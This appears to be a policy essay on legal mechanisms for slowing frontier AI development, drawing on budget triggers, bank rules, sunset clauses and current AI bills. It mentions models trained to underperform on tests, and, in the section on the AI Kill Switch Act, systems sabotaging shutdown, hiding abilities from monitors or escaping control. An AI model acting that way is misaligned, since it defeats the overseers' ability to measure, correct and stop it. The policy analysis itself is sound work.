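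Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on the industry's knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, but only once China, the European Union and many other countries had done so.

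Private auditors can be captured too. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and checked their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI authority could adopt all three changes from the start.

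The auditors and their methods will take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would displace state law than on how to measure risk or who would assess it.

### Overriding the authority

A government that has no lawful way to overrule the authority in an emergency may abolish it instead. Britain's central bank law is a useful model. It lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, though no government has used this power. The Treasury must issue the instructions by a formal order, which lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

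Under an AI law, an order to loosen a limit should take effect only after a delay, because three months of unrestricted training might be enough to produce a model that nobody can recall. An order to tighten a limit could apply at once. If a rival country stopped complying with a joint slowdown, a large majority of the legislature could waive the delay. These rules would help less in the United States, where a president who dislikes the published procedure can replace the people who run the authority.

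### The democratic objection

In *Slaughter*, the majority argued that officials answer to voters only if they answer to the president. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues by contrast in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a legislature may legitimately hand power to independent officials, but only under strict conditions. The legislature must be able to state a clear goal, and the public's preferences about that goal must be fairly settled. Delegation must solve a real commitment problem, and there must be good reason to expect the authority's tools to work. The officials must not make major choices about who gains and loses, about society's values or about who holds political power.

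A slowdown clearly involves a commitment problem, but Tucker's other conditions are harder to meet. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nobody has run a long slowdown before. Delaying AI would also affect jobs, medical research and military strength. By Tucker's standards, an authority that could decide for itself whether the country should slow down would have too much power.

An authority with a narrower task would be easier to justify. The legislature could decide in advance which abilities or accidents should start a slowdown and how far the slowdown may go, leaving the authority to judge whether those conditions hold. Tucker also wants officials to publish the principles they will follow and to explain their decisions to the legislature. An AI authority's explanations should include the test results behind each decision, except details that would help someone misuse a model.

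### Current proposals

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has rules and a review process in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bans.

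The new department would not be a conservative authority, because a cabinet secretary can be fired by the president at any time and will usually be as impatient as the president. The bill's strength is that the pause continues by default, so a president who neglected the department would prolong it. By contrast, Obama's failure to appoint anyone to the Medicare board left it without a defender. But a president who wanted to end the pause could appoint a willing secretary and approve weak rules. This could be more embarrassing if the pause could not end until the expert advisory board, which the bill also creates, had published its opinion of the rules.

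A rival draft, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would give a federal centre for AI standards inside the Department of Commerce a basis in statute. The executive can already act quickly through that department. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the administration used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company had to withdraw it from everyone. Anthropic said that the order did not detail the security concern. Because the government can choose whether to use this power, having it does not commit the government to act.

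Anthropic's plan is modeled on the FAA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, as it can with aircraft. The detailed version from Anthropic (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to hire an independent evaluator to assess four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, but the Gujarat experiment is a reason to do so in every case.

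The plan mainly covers deployment, so a company could keep developing a model it was not allowed to sell. Amodei accepts that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, and has since proposed speed limits. The FAA is also part of the Department of Transportation, so copying its structure would leave the president in charge.

Anthropic offers several safeguards against an overbearing agency, which might have to ask a court to impose penalties, act only on listed violations and treat all developers alike. These are sensible precautions, especially after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a contract dispute in February. But an impatient government is more likely to do too little, and under the plan the agency "may" act, but doesn't have to, when an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe. The plan would be a much stronger commitment device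 if it changed "may" to "must" and let others sue if the agency failed to act.

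## Writing automatic triggers and deadlines into law

Under Anthropic's plan, an agency that learns of a catastrophic risk may still decide to do nothing. An automatic trigger would remove that choice. It is a legal provision that imposes a set consequence, such as a slowdown, when a measured event occurs or a date arrives, without a new decision. A government impatient with the slowdown would then have to act to stop it.

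Like any commitment device, a trigger holds only if the government would lose more than it would gain by overriding it. Legislatures have tried many times to bind their own budgets with triggers, usually with poor results.

### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

A trigger needs a measure, a threshold, someone to certify that the measure has crossed it, a consequence, and a way out. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which Congress passed in December 1985 to eliminate the US budget deficit, had problems with nearly all of these parts.

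The measure was officials' forecast of the deficit for each fiscal year, and the threshold fell in steps from $171.9 billion for 1986 to zero for 1991. If the forecast was too high, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditor, the GAO, would certify the gap, and across-the-board cuts would close it. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from domestic programmes, although Social Security and many programmes for the poor were exempt. Congress could suspend the process in a war or recession.

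The certifier was the first part to fail. In July 1986, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the Comptroller General could not order cuts because Congress could remove him. The Act's fallback required Congress to vote for the cuts, which the trigger was meant to avoid. A 1987 law gave the certifier's job to the president's budget office, raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion, and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

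The measure was also easy to manipulate. An optimistic forecast could avoid the cuts, and no cuts followed if the deficit later turned out larger. In 1989 Congress moved a military payday from the start of October to the end of September, which shifted about $3 billion of pay into a fiscal year that had already passed the deficit test.

Cuts of $11.7 billion took effect in March 1986. But by the summer of 1990, the law called for cuts of about $85 billion, enough to cut many programmes by a third or more. That November, Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the deficit targets with limits on the spending and tax bills that Congress passed. The threat of these cuts had some effect, since their agreement also reduced projected deficits by nearly $500 billion over five years. The deficit for 1990 was still $221 billion, though, against an original target of $36 billion.

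### Medicare's payments to doctors

In 1997 Congress tied Medicare's fees for doctors to a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate. If total spending on doctors' services grew faster than a target linked to economic growth, fees would fall the next year. The formula cut fees by about 5% in 2002. Doctors complained, and some threatened to stop seeing Medicare patients. From 2003 onwards Congress passed 17 laws to prevent further cuts.

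Whenever Congress cancelled a cut, spending stayed above the target, and the formula added the difference to later cuts. The cut due had grown to about 21% by 2010 and about 27% by 2012, so each postponement made the next one harder to refuse. Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate, although the Congressional Budget Office expected the repeal law to add $141 billion to deficits over about ten years.

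After 2002, Congress kept postponing the cuts the formula required. The formula was still of some use, because Congress usually paid for the postponements with savings elsewhere, many of them in health care.

### The Budget Control Act

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 gave a committee of 12 members of Congress until late November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. Failure would trigger automatic cuts of about $109 billion a year from January 2013, split equally between defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and domestic programmes, which Democrats wanted to protect. The drafters expected both parties to find these cuts intolerable and reach a deal to avoid them.

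After the committee failed, Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's to $85 billion, but they took effect on 1 March 2013. President Obama and most defence-minded Republicans opposed them. By the standard in the first section, the Act bound the government that year. Both parties disliked the cuts, but cancelling them required a new law, and the parties could not agree on a replacement.

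Congress did act quickly when the cuts caused harm it noticed. Air traffic controllers began taking unpaid leave on 21 April, which delayed flights, and within a week both chambers had passed a bill that let the aviation regulator move money to end the delays. Four budget deals then brought broader relief. The first, in 2013, restored $63 billion over two years, and the third, in 2018, raised the limits by nearly $300 billion over two years. By then both parties favoured a trade in which defence and domestic programmes both got more money.

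The cut to Medicare payments, which the Act limited to 2%, survived much better. Congress suspended it during the pandemic, from May 2020 to March 2022, but otherwise kept it and extended it well beyond its original end in 2021. Each extension counted as a saving that could pay for something else, so ending the cut would have left a gap in the budget. The size of the cut may also have mattered, since Congress let doctors lose 2% this way but would not let them lose 21% under the Sustainable Growth Rate.

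### Capital triggers for failing banks

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many made riskier loans instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. A 1991 law took away some of the regulators' discretion. It sorts banks into five classes by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. As a bank's capital falls, regulators must restrict its growth and dividends and demand a plan to raise more. Once its tangible capital is no more than 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to close it or take it over, unless they explain in writing why another course would work better.

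Regulators have mostly applied these rules, even when doing so was unpleasant, as in the 2008 financial crisis. But GAO found in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital figures tend to fall after a bank's loans have gone bad. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023.

The officials who certified banks' capital levels were another weakness. In 2008 a regulator allowed IndyMac, a large mortgage lender, to backdate $18 million of new capital, which kept it in the top capital category for a few more weeks. The bank failed that July. The public knows about the backdating because the 1991 law requires an inspector general to review any failure that causes a large loss. An AI law could easily copy that requirement by mandating an outside review of every serious incident and of what officials knew beforehand.

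### The Swiss levy on heating fuel

Switzerland introduced a carbon levy on heating oil, natural gas and other fossil heating fuels in 2008, at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide. Government rules set emissions targets for these fuels and specified how much the levy would rise if the country missed them. It rose to 36 francs in 2010, 60 in 2014, 84 in 2016, 96 in 2018 and 120 in 2022. Some of the rules had two thresholds, so that a narrow miss led to a smaller increase than a wide one.

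The last increase was the hardest test of the trigger. On 13 June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected a new climate law that would have allowed a levy of up to 210 francs. Weeks later, official figures showed that emissions from heating fuels in 2020 were 31% below their 1990 level, short of the 33% cut that the old rules required, so the levy rose in January 2022 despite the vote.

The vote doesn't prove that the Swiss government wanted to avoid raising the tax on heating. Ministers had supported the stricter law, and people who voted against it did not necessarily want to weaken the existing one. Still, it was an awkward time to raise the tax, and the government could have prevented the increase by amending its own ordinance, without asking parliament.

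A rise of 24 francs per tonne adds about 6 centimes to the price of a litre of heating oil. About two-thirds of the revenue goes back to residents and businesses, and companies with high emissions can avoid the levy by committing to reduce them. Few people therefore had much reason to fight an increase. The trigger could not raise the levy above the legal maximum of 120 francs, and the law for 2025 to 2030 left the rate there.

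### Why some triggers survived

| Trigger | Consequence | Who bears it | What escape takes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings | Cuts of $11.7 billion in 1986; about $85 billion due in 1990 | Many federal programmes | New law | Small cut took effect; Congress replaced the law before the large one |
| Medicare fee formula | Fee cut of about 5% in 2002; about 21% due in 2015 | Doctors | New law | One cut, 17 overrides, then repeal |
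| Budget Control Act | $85 billion in 2013 | Defence and domestic programmes | New law | Took effect; four later deals softened it |
| Bank capital rules | Restrictions, then closure | Owners and managers of weak banks | Regulator's written reasons | Applied, but often too late |
| Swiss levy | A few centimes per litre at each step | Buyers of heating fuel, who get much of the money back | Change to government rules | Five increases |

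Whether an automatic consequence takes effect seems to depend most on its size. Small cuts under the American budget laws usually took effect and large ones usually did not, even when the same law required both and the same people bore them. Starting with small cuts is not enough by itself, though. The Medicare formula's cuts began small but became large because the formula carried forward every cut that Congress cancelled.

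Automatic triggers are harder to keep in force when the losses are concentrated. Doctors knew exactly what they would lose and had the means to lobby, while a Swiss household paid a little more and got some of it back. Weak banks also had a lot to lose, but the 1991 law dealt with them one at a time. Healthy banks had no reason to rescue them, because healthy banks' premiums pay for the insurance fund.

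Congress could override all three American budget triggers only by passing a new law, but this protected them less than one might expect, because Congress passed one whenever enough members agreed on an alternative. The 2013 cuts stayed in place for a while because members disagreed about what should replace them. Opponents of an AI slowdown would find it easier to agree, because they could all support having no limit.

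Five cases are too few to separate these explanations properly. Switzerland differs from the United States in many other ways, including a political culture in which the main parties govern together. But the two Medicare cuts were made in the same country and programme, so the contrast between them strongly suggests that size mattered.

### What an AI trigger could measure

Legislators could tie a slowdown to the computing power used in training, to test scores, to how well a model predicts text, to how much AI research AI systems are doing, or to accidents. Measures that give results earlier tend to reflect danger less directly.

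| Measure | When officials can know it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better methods produce the same abilities with less |
| Perplexity | During the first stage of training | Ignores later training |
| Capability index | After training | Companies would want their models to score badly |
| AI's share of AI research | While the research is under way | Companies hold the records |
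| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | The first serious one may be too late |

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run a model. It is the easiest of the five to check, and existing laws already use it. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. As the previous section explained, a fixed limit goes out of date within a few years at most. The EU can partly make up for this because, as CSIS notes, its rules also let officials designate smaller models directly, which could catch a dangerous model that used little compute.

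A capability index combines many tests into one score. Lifland and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests added to make it harder to game. Companies now compete for high scores, but they would want low ones if a high score triggered a slowdown. A company could leave out the tools that make its model most useful, or train it to do worse on anything that looks like a test. Private questions would help only if the tests resembled ordinary work. Evaluators inside the company could also compare the scores with what its staff were getting the model to do.

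OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means the model is on average about as unsure as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

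In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress on perplexity is key to understanding advances in AI. The post proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. The proposal includes a threshold and a condition for lifting it, but it is voluntary, and someone would still have to certify that a company had met the condition.

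The proposal's main advantage is that companies could set a limit before they know which dangerous abilities to test for. But models can reach a limit sooner than anyone planned. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If legislators had set a limit 0.05 below the best current model's loss, they would have had more than two years to prepare at the old rate, but only about four months at the new one.

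Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 700 on the same document. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A limit of 0.6 would stop only the second company. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same text.

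Perplexity also does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their answers to write code, solve problems and act as assistants. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models more dangerous without changing the loss that officials monitor.

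AI's share of AI research may be a closer measure of the concern when a slowdown is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors too quickly. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, and moving resources to other work when a company exceeds one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. But if a company can keep working only while AI's reported share stays low, it will be tempted to credit its human staff with more of the research than they did.

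No single measure is good enough, so a sensible law would probably start the slowdown when any one of two or three measures crossed its threshold. A company would then have to game all of them at once to avoid a slowdown. This rule would also produce more false alarms, which is another reason to make the first step small.

### Incidents and the House shutdown bill

A trigger based on incidents is easier to explain to voters than one based on a loss of 0.68. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

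Any of these would count as a covered incident if it happened outside structured testing:

- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

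The first threshold is low compared with those in state bills, which according to CSIS define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The other three set no minimum level of harm, so a coding assistant hiding one small mistake from its monitor might qualify. If such an event automatically shut down a major AI system, shutdowns could be so frequent that Congress would soon repeal the law.

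The bill avoids this problem by giving up automatic action. The Secretary "may" order a proportionate response after determining that an incident occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The President can dismiss all three. Each year, the Secretary must also revise the definitions of the companies and systems covered, so an administration could exempt a company without asking Congress.

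Other provisions would make the bill hard for companies to resist. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, the request fails. A company that defies an order can be fined up to $20 million a day. At first, the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. For the smallest of these companies, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year of that revenue.

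To make this a commitment device, Congress could require the Secretary to act after deaths or large losses, and keep "may" for other incidents. It would also need to extend the consequences to training, because the actions the bill lists concern only running a model or giving people access to it, and a company could still train the next one. The bill also doesn't specify when an order ends, so the Secretary would decide that as well as whether to act.

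Excluding tests also has a drawback, because a model that sabotaged its own shutdown in a realistic test would give the earliest warning without setting off the trigger. But if companies' own tests could trigger a shutdown, the companies would have a reason to test less. Counting only results from outside evaluators, in tests that companies can't refuse, would avoid most of that problem.

Even a bill this flexible may struggle to pass. CSIS reports that a shutdown provision was among the most controversial parts of a California bill vetoed in 2024, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has such a provision.

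### Choosing the consequence

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, set out four options for slowing American companies. A law could make any of these options the consequence of a trigger, although they were not written for that purpose.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. The second option controls how companies divide their compute. For example, at least 70% would go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, so they would gain little by hiding other research in it. The government would measure the models' abilities and adjust the shares.

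The third option is to limit which AI models companies may use for AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. A monthly risk of 1% adds up to more than 11% over a year, which many people would find shockingly high.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk ceiling would be ideal if governments could run it well, because companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety. But it would make a poor trigger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might proceed dangerously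 with official approval. IndyMac's regulator gave way even over a number, which was much easier to check than a safety case would be.

Controls on compute are easier to verify, but companies can game them too. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), AI policy writer Anton Leicht groups slowdown measures into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits, such as controls on compute, are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but Leicht writes that they "seem fairly easy to game". Leicht thinks a sustainable slowdown would use all three types of measure in sequence.

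*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the most detailed proposal for an input limit, estimates that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In the paper's example, a company that now uses 64% of its compute for such research would have to move most of that compute to other uses. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals perhaps every two weeks for an auditor to check.

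On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that it is hard to define what counts as capabilities research. A company could label a project as safety work, use computers the auditor doesn't know about, or train new models on the answers it sells to customers. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

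A waiting period before companies use new models for AI research is a smaller step. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods still require auditors to track compute, because a company could otherwise use the new model on unmonitored chips.

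*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds the two approaches about equally good, with a slight preference for caps. Caps slow research immediately, while deployment lags have more effect in the long run, so the best policy would use both.

Budget triggers that shift compute from research to customers would also soften the immediate economic effects of a slowdown, which is another reason to favour them over stopping research. The company would have more to sell, and customers would get better or cheaper service. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested shifting some of Meta's compute this way, and that David Sacks, a sceptic of self-improving AI, has made a similar case for building products instead. A full pause has no comparable group of supporters who would benefit immediately.

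Companies would still lose something they value highly, and there are only a few of them, so they could organise against the rule more easily than Medicare's doctors did. Tightening the rule gradually would help. A law might begin by limiting capabilities research to 50% of compute, then lower the limit by 10 percentage points in each quarter that the chosen measures stayed above their thresholds, reaching 10% after four such quarters. If the legislature cancelled one step, the next should still be 10 points, not 20, so that cancelled cuts don't accumulate as they did under the Medicare formula.

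The Swiss levy took 14 years to reach its maximum, and AI may become dangerous sooner than that. Gradual steps therefore have to start early, at a level of ability that is not yet dangerous. Later steps may still fail, because the government gains more from overriding them as the benefits of AI grow. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a progressive tax on research compute with a hard cap above it. The tax would deal with harms that build up slowly, such as those society needs time to adapt to, while the cap would guard against sudden ones such as loss of control. A separate cap on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The tax could also bring in revenue that a government would lose by repealing it, much as Congress would have lost the savings from the 2% Medicare cut.

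Preparation matters whichever consequence legislators choose. Leicht expects politicians to want a slowdown soon and, if nobody has prepared anything better, to turn to blunt measures such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. Harsh measures adopted in a panic would probably be the easiest to abandon a few months later.

### Deadlines in existing AI laws

A fixed date is the simplest trigger, because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But legislators have postponed the most demanding deadlines in AI law so far.

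The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet its main duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay. A spokesman for the European Commission replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. The EU then moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. It also moved the deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

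The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards were late, so companies could not know how to comply. That was true, and a patient government might also have agreed to a delay. But the EU had known for years that it needed the standards, and an impatient government can use unfinished preparation as an excuse. The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed the standards were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates alone, which at least prevents a slow Commission from controlling when the duties begin.

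Colorado's law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 despite reservations, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but a special session of the legislature in August 2025 moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before any of the original duties took effect, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

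The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, although companies had asked for a delay to those as well. As with the budget triggers, the measure that took effect on time had smaller consequences. The duties were lighter than the delayed ones, mostly concerned documentation and risk assessment, and applied to fewer companies. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

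Neither the EU nor Colorado attached any negative consequence to postponement. A slowdown law could make delay less attractive by stating what happens if the detailed rules are not ready. For instance, if the authority missed the deadline for approving a method of measuring capabilities, a simple and fairly strict limit on training compute would apply until it approved one. Companies that disliked the limit would have a reason to help finish the detailed rules on time.

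## Choosing when a slowdown law expires

The EU and Colorado postponed the start dates of their AI rules. Legislators also have to decide when a slowdown law ends. They often add a sunset clause to a law, so that it lapses on a set date unless they renew it. A sunset clause can win votes for a slowdown law, but it also ends the slowdown if nobody acts.

### How an expiry date changes the default

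Blocking a law is easier than passing one. In the United States, a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. When a restriction on AI expires, people who want to speed up need only block its renewal at one of these points, and people who want caution have the same advantage when a permission to develop AI expires.

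In the example from the first section, a pause causes an immediate loss of 10 and avoids later harm of 14, and the government has β = 0.6. Suppose that each further year of the pause brings the same loss and benefit, and that passing a contested law uses up 2 units' worth of the government's time and political support.

If the pause has no expiry date, the government would gain 1.6 by dropping it but lose 2 by passing the repeal, so the pause continues. If the pause has an expiry date, the government can let it end without passing a law. Renewing it would lose the government 2, so even a government that would like another year may not vote for one. With β = 0.8, another year is worth 1.2, which is less than the 2 lost by renewing. Only a government with β above 12/14, or about 0.86, would renew at the last minute.

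An earlier renewal vote helps because, a year before the pause expires, the original government values another year of it at 2.4, just enough to justify the effort of passing the law. But the government would rather make that effort later, and if it delays the vote until the pause is about to end, it will no longer want to renew. A sunset clause should therefore set the renewal vote for a date at least a year before expiry and require each chamber to vote then.

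### Two American bans that lapsed

In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. In 2004 about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep the ban, and President George W. Bush said he would sign an extension. That March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach an extension to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill by 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban expired on 13 September.

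Present bias explains little of this. Republicans now controlled Congress, and most of them had never supported the ban. The evidence for it was also weak, since Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, expected renewal to have at most a small effect on gun violence. But because the ban had an expiry date, opponents didn't have to repeal a popular law. Supporters have needed a new law ever since, and in 2013, after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, the Senate rejected one by 60 votes to 40.

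The offshore drilling bans are a clearer case of time inconsistency. From 1981 Congress used its yearly spending laws to ban the government from leasing parts of the seabed for oil and gas, and the bans eventually covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. Congress renewed them every year for more than 25 years. Then petrol reached a record of about $4.11 a gallon in July 2008, four months before an election. President Bush lifted a separate executive ban and urged Congress to drop its own. Democratic leaders wanted to keep some limits, but they needed to pass a spending bill to keep the government open, and they let the bans lapse at the end of September.

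New drilling could not have helped drivers that year. The government's energy forecasters had estimated that opening these waters would not significantly affect oil production or prices before 2030. By December petrol cost less than $2 a gallon. The lapse did little damage, because leasing takes years and the government sold no new leases off either coast in the following decade. If an AI slowdown law lapsed in a similar way, a company that had kept its chips and staff ready could resume training a model within days.

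### Swiss crops and American virus research

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030. Research is still legal, and a national programme that finished in 2012 found no health or environmental risks specific to the genetic modification of crops. It also found that Swiss farmers would gain little from growing modified crops. Most consumers were sceptical and the main farmers' union supported the ban, so few people had reason to fight to end it.

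In 2016 the Swiss government proposed extending the ban on growing genetically modified crops and preparing rules that would let farmers grow them in designated zones after it ended. Parliament accepted the extension and rejected the rules. This is some evidence that the ban bound the government, although parliament wanted to keep the ban. It also shows how people who favour a moratorium can prolong it by refusing to prepare a replacement.

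In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had a policy for judging such research. It affected 18 projects at first, though officials soon let some of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department replaced it with a review process.

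The pause gave officials three years to write the rules, but the rules were weak. Funding agencies chose which projects to send for review and sent only a handful in the first five years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause until a stricter policy was ready.

### Temporary laws that lasted

Many measures outlive their expiry dates. The US tax cuts of 2001 were due to end after 2010. Congress extended them for two years, then in January 2013 made them permanent for individuals earning up to $400,000. In 2025 it made permanent most of the expiring 2017 tax cuts for individuals. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire. Britain's income tax, which Parliament brought back in 1842 for three years, still expires every April unless Parliament renews it.

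The best-known attempt to count how often sunset clauses end the programs they cover looked at American state agencies. From 1976, about 35 states passed laws that would abolish agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. A 1982 survey by Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, covered about 1,500 reviews and found that states had abolished roughly one agency in five. Many of those were minor bodies such as licensing boards. Agencies have staff and clients who will defend them, so restrictions on powerful companies could expire much more often.

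| Law | Who would gain if it lapsed | Visible cost of keeping it | Replacement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault weapons ban | Gun makers and many gun owners | Low for most people | None | Lapsed |
| Offshore drilling bans | Oil companies and, supposedly, drivers | High petrol prices | None | Lapsed |
| Swiss crop ban | Few people | Very low | Parliament refused to write one | Extended five times |
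| Virus research pause | Some virologists | Low outside the field | Review process | Replaced |
| 2001 tax cuts | Hardly anyone, directly | Larger deficits, which few voters feel | None | Mostly permanent |

Laws tend to survive when the people who would lose from their expiry are organised or numerous. Lawmakers can drop even a ban that has been renewed many times if its drawbacks become visible. A restriction can end without leaving a gap if a replacement is ready, but this helps only if the replacement works.

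The tax cuts also show the risk of relying on defaults. They worked like permissions that expire. If Congress had done nothing in 2010, taxes would have risen and deficits would have been lower, but it acted because nearly every taxpayer would have noticed the change. Congress could face similar pressure to renew expiring permissions for AI, because most users would notice if their model stopped working.

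### A pause for a fixed number of years

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that State Senator Jerry McNerney is proposing the moratorium.

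A pause with a fixed end gives companies some certainty. AEI makes this argument for a different moratorium, a temporary ban on state AI laws. It describes the ban as trading "legislative flexibility for market certainty", and suggests five years might be better than ten because that would still give Congress time to study the technology. Companies facing a believable five-year pause on self-improving AI could plan around it by moving staff and chips to other products.

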